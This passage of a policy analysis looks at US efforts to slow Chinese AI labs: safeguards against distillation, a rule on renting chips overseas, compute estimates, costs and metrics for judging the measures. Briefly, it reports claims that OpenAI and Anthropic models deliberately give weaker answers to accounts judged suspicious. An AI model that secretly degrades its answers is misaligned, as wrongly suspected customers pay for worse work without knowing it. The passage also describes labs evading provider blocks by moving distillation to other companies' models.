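The last aim is to protect American companies' revenue. Chinese models have taken at least 30 per cent of business customers' tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in every week since 8 February 2026, and reached 46 per cent by the middle of the year, according to the news site Forkast. That share greatly overstates the money involved. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00. If every Chinese token in the peak week had cost the lower price and every other token the higher one, Chinese developers would have taken about 2 per cent of the revenue:

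(0.46 × $0.14) ÷ (0.46 × $0.14 + 0.54 × $5.00) ≈ 2.3 per cent

Revenue is a better measure than tokens. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. Neither measure shows how much of the Chinese firms' sales depended on distillation, since customers might have chosen their models for the price anyway.

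### The reported delays

The most direct evidence on Chinese labs comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It cites anonymous people familiar with the companies. The table separates what they said had happened from what they expected, and includes an internal DeepSeek estimate from October.

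| Lab | Effect | Cause given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its November release | Partly company safeguards | Happened |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Remote-access rule | Forecast |
| Moonshot | Slower work, and a switch to distilling Google's and Meta's models | Company safeguards | Happened |
| Moonshot | Time between major releases grows from six months to twelve or more | Total loss of overseas computing | Conditional forecast |
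| DeepSeek | Lag grows from three to six months to nine | Complete end to distillation | Conditional forecast |

The sources attribute the effects so far to the safeguards. The rule took effect more than halfway through the month, so it can't explain much of Z.AI's missed deadline. Even the safeguards were only part of the reason, and developers often release large models late.

Moonshot's twelve-month figure is for losing all its overseas computing, which is harsher than the rule, because BIS may grant licences and smaller rentals need none. In that case, its next major model, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027. The company is unusually exposed. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) summarises a report by The Information that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal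 to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The sources may also have reasons to exaggerate. Someone at a lab might blame Washington for a delay that has other causes, or hope that reports of damage will encourage Beijing to negotiate. DeepSeek's estimate is less suspect because its researchers made it in internal discussions, but it is still a guess about something that hasn't happened.

Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta is the clearest sign that blocking a lab does not necessarily deter it. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes. If they are nearly as good as Claude for this purpose, Anthropic's safeguards have delayed Moonshot and sent its queries to other American companies. Anthropic would record a success even if the total number of attempts stayed the same.

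Z.AI's interim model also makes the delay of GLM-5.5 harder to interpret. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, customers who were waiting for GLM-5.5 already have much of what they wanted, in a model that is cheaper to run. Delaying one model's release may therefore add little to the lag.

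### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

The rule matters more if rented chips are a large part of China's supply. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that Chinese companies rented between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most they could have rented. King started with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't run clouds, and the capacity that American AI labs use. That left about 9 million for everyone else. The lower figure is the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true number is close to it.

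Two other estimates are similar. Analysts at the publication ChinaTalk estimate that about 1 million H100-equivalents are rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented chips, at 2.7 million, so the rented share would be 37 per cent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Garcia Herrero cites, puts the share at 23 per cent in 2026 and expects it could reach 32 per cent in 2027. None of these estimates uses cloud companies' own records, because the companies don't publish them. But even the lowest share is large enough to matter to Chinese labs.

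Most of it probably comes from big contracts, which will need licences. In December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reports, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200 chips:

15,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 540 million TPP

That is 45 times the threshold. Tencent would have to find dozens of unconnected operators to replace the contract by renting a small number of chips from each.

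Chinese labs could try smuggling again. Parekh says they came to prefer remote access after an American crackdown on smuggling about a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about as much as King's lower estimate of rented computing, so a revival of smuggling could cancel much of the rule's effect. Trade statistics might reveal a revival through gaps like the one in 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

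### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated its computing power from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

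The result was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The margin of error is wide because no photograph shows what is in the racks, and the researchers' 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the uncertainty doesn't change the broad conclusion.

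Comparing one site with another doesn't settle what a Chinese lab can train, though. Horinger has more than 100 times the computing power that the November rule lets a lab rent at one foreign data centre without a licence. The more relevant question is whether Huawei can replace the rented chips as well as meet the demand it already has:

670,000 rented H100-equivalents ÷ 81,000 ≈ 8 sites the size of Horinger

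Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to 0.76 H100s, for a total of about 690,000 H100-equivalents, so replacing the rented computing would take about as many additional 910Cs as Huawei had already sold.

Huawei can't quickly replace the US chips that restricted labs lose. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because demand in China exceeded supply. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The company is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get memory from abroad.

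Buildings and electricity constrain China less than chips do. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. China would have space for many more chips if it could make or buy them.

A single lab may still do well despite the restrictions. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). According to Garcia Herrero, that chip and a Chinese rival are 55 to 75 per cent slower than the H100. At those speeds, DeepSeek's new chips would together have the computing power of 40,000 to 72,000 H100s, at least 19 times what it used to train V3.

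DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. It is easier to move the running of a finished model to Chinese hardware than the training of a new one. SemiAnalysis said in an older report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

Many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home, as Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* describes. The rule threatens the training, for which Chinese chips are less suitable. But Huawei's progress will soften the effect, because when its chips take over running models, Nvidia chips already in China can be used for training. Some labs are going further. Z.AI has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware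 Claims* examines Meituan's account of training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

### What the restrictions cost

Nvidia's lost sales to China are the easiest cost to estimate, though the hardest to attribute to one government. Based on the last reported quarter, those sales were worth $9.6 billion a year. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all of them, according to Parekh. But Beijing had also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, so some of that revenue was probably disappearing anyway.

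The loss in Southeast Asia follows more directly from the November rule. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told partners there it was temporarily suspending shipments. If Nvidia resumes them once buyers have licences, most of the sales will be delayed rather than lost. The same goes for part of the $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business that SemiAnalysis reports.

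Rental prices have fallen, though not by much. An hour on a B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a drop of 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). For an operator that rents out 1,000 of these chips around the clock, the difference is about $380,000 a month:

1,000 chips × $0.53 × 720 hours = $381,600

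The chips still cost 58 per cent more to rent than a year earlier. The figures come from the broker Liquid Compute, whose chief executive said prices had already been falling in October, before BIS announced the rule. An operator whose Chinese tenant leaves may earn nothing from those chips until it finds another tenant, which is a much bigger problem than a 7 per cent discount.

Banks share that risk. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans from groups of banks) to Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. She estimates that 32 per cent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or as much as 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Many Chinese customers had reserved computing for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and lenders may have counted on that income.

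Nobody has measured how much the restrictions burden researchers and ordinary customers, who face identity checks, blocked requests and changes to their software. Chinese researchers told The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic also give weaker answers to accounts they consider suspicious. If that is right, a wrongly suspected customer might pay full price for worse answers and blame the model. The companies could publish how many decisions they reverse on appeal, which would give a minimum for the number of mistakes.

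The restrictions also give buyers more reason to choose Chinese chips. In China this effect will probably last, because no one wants to depend on a supplier that Washington or Beijing may cut off. Elsewhere it should be small for now, since Huawei doesn't have enough chips to export. A Malaysian operator that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips is more likely to wait than to switch. That could change if Huawei increases production while the five-country licence is still in force.

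### The case for and against

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for acting against distillation now because AI systems are starting to speed up AI research, so abilities that a Chinese lab copies today could help it build its next model faster. MiniMax has said that M2.7 was its first model to help with its own training. If progress compounds like this, delaying a lab by a few months could matter more than it seems. The argument favours safeguards that work immediately over sanctions that take a year.

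On the chip controls, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot make up the shortage and that China's need for computing is growing faster than its supply. Epoch AI's estimates support this. But the paper overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's output is nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, a hundredfold increase would take it to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 level.

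Closing off rentals would achieve little if Washington then approved the chips for sale. CFR calculates that selling China three million H200s would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so those sales would be more than four times King's lower estimate of rented computing.

Nvidia opposes limiting foreign clouds on commercial grounds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, published before the rule, quotes the company as saying that export controls had already handed the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors, and that America "cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Huawei's shortage makes that loss unlikely in the next year or two, but it is a reasonable fear over five years. By then, customers may find a competitor's software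 as hard to leave as Nvidia's is now.

The Carnegie Endowment suggests that earlier administrations might have deliberately let Chinese companies rent American cloud computing. Rentals would have shown Washington what those companies were doing, kept them as customers of American technology, and given it access it could later threaten to cut off. The first reason is weak, because King knows of no cloud provider that tells the government how much computing Chinese customers rent. Licence applications would tell BIS more, provided it approves enough of them for operators to bother applying. The argument about leverage is better, because BIS can threaten to stop rentals during a negotiation. Once it has stopped them, it has leverage only if it is willing to restore them.

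A shortage of chips can also lead engineers to find more efficient methods. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes that Chinese firms have responded to export restrictions by innovating, and GLM-5.4 looks like a recent example. But American labs can adopt the same methods once they are public, and they have many more chips to use them on. Better methods may therefore help a Chinese lab match today's American models without closing the gap.

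### What to measure over the next year

Comparing Z.AI and Moonshot could help separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the rule. Both labs distilled American models, but Moonshot depends much more on overseas data centres. If both fall further behind by a similar amount, the safeguards are the likelier cause. If Moonshot slows much more than Z.AI after the February licence deadline, the rule probably matters. The comparison will be imperfect because Z.AI also seems to use some computing abroad, and BIS might grant a licence for one lab and not the other.

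| Aim | What to measure by December 2027 | Would count in favour | Would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter distillation | Attempts, counted in the same way at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta | Attempts fall at all four | Attempts move to whichever company has the weakest defences |
| Slow Chinese frontier models | Lag in months on a fixed set of tests | Lag reaches nine months and stays there | Lag remains at three to six months |
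| Keep military users off US computing | Procurement records and customs data that show who obtained US chips or cloud services | Fewer military-linked buyers succeed | Buyers turn to smuggled chips or rentals below the threshold |
| Protect US revenue | US model, chip and cloud sales outside China, and Chinese developers' share of revenue | US sales grow and the Chinese share falls | Lost chip and cloud sales exceed any gain for US model developers |
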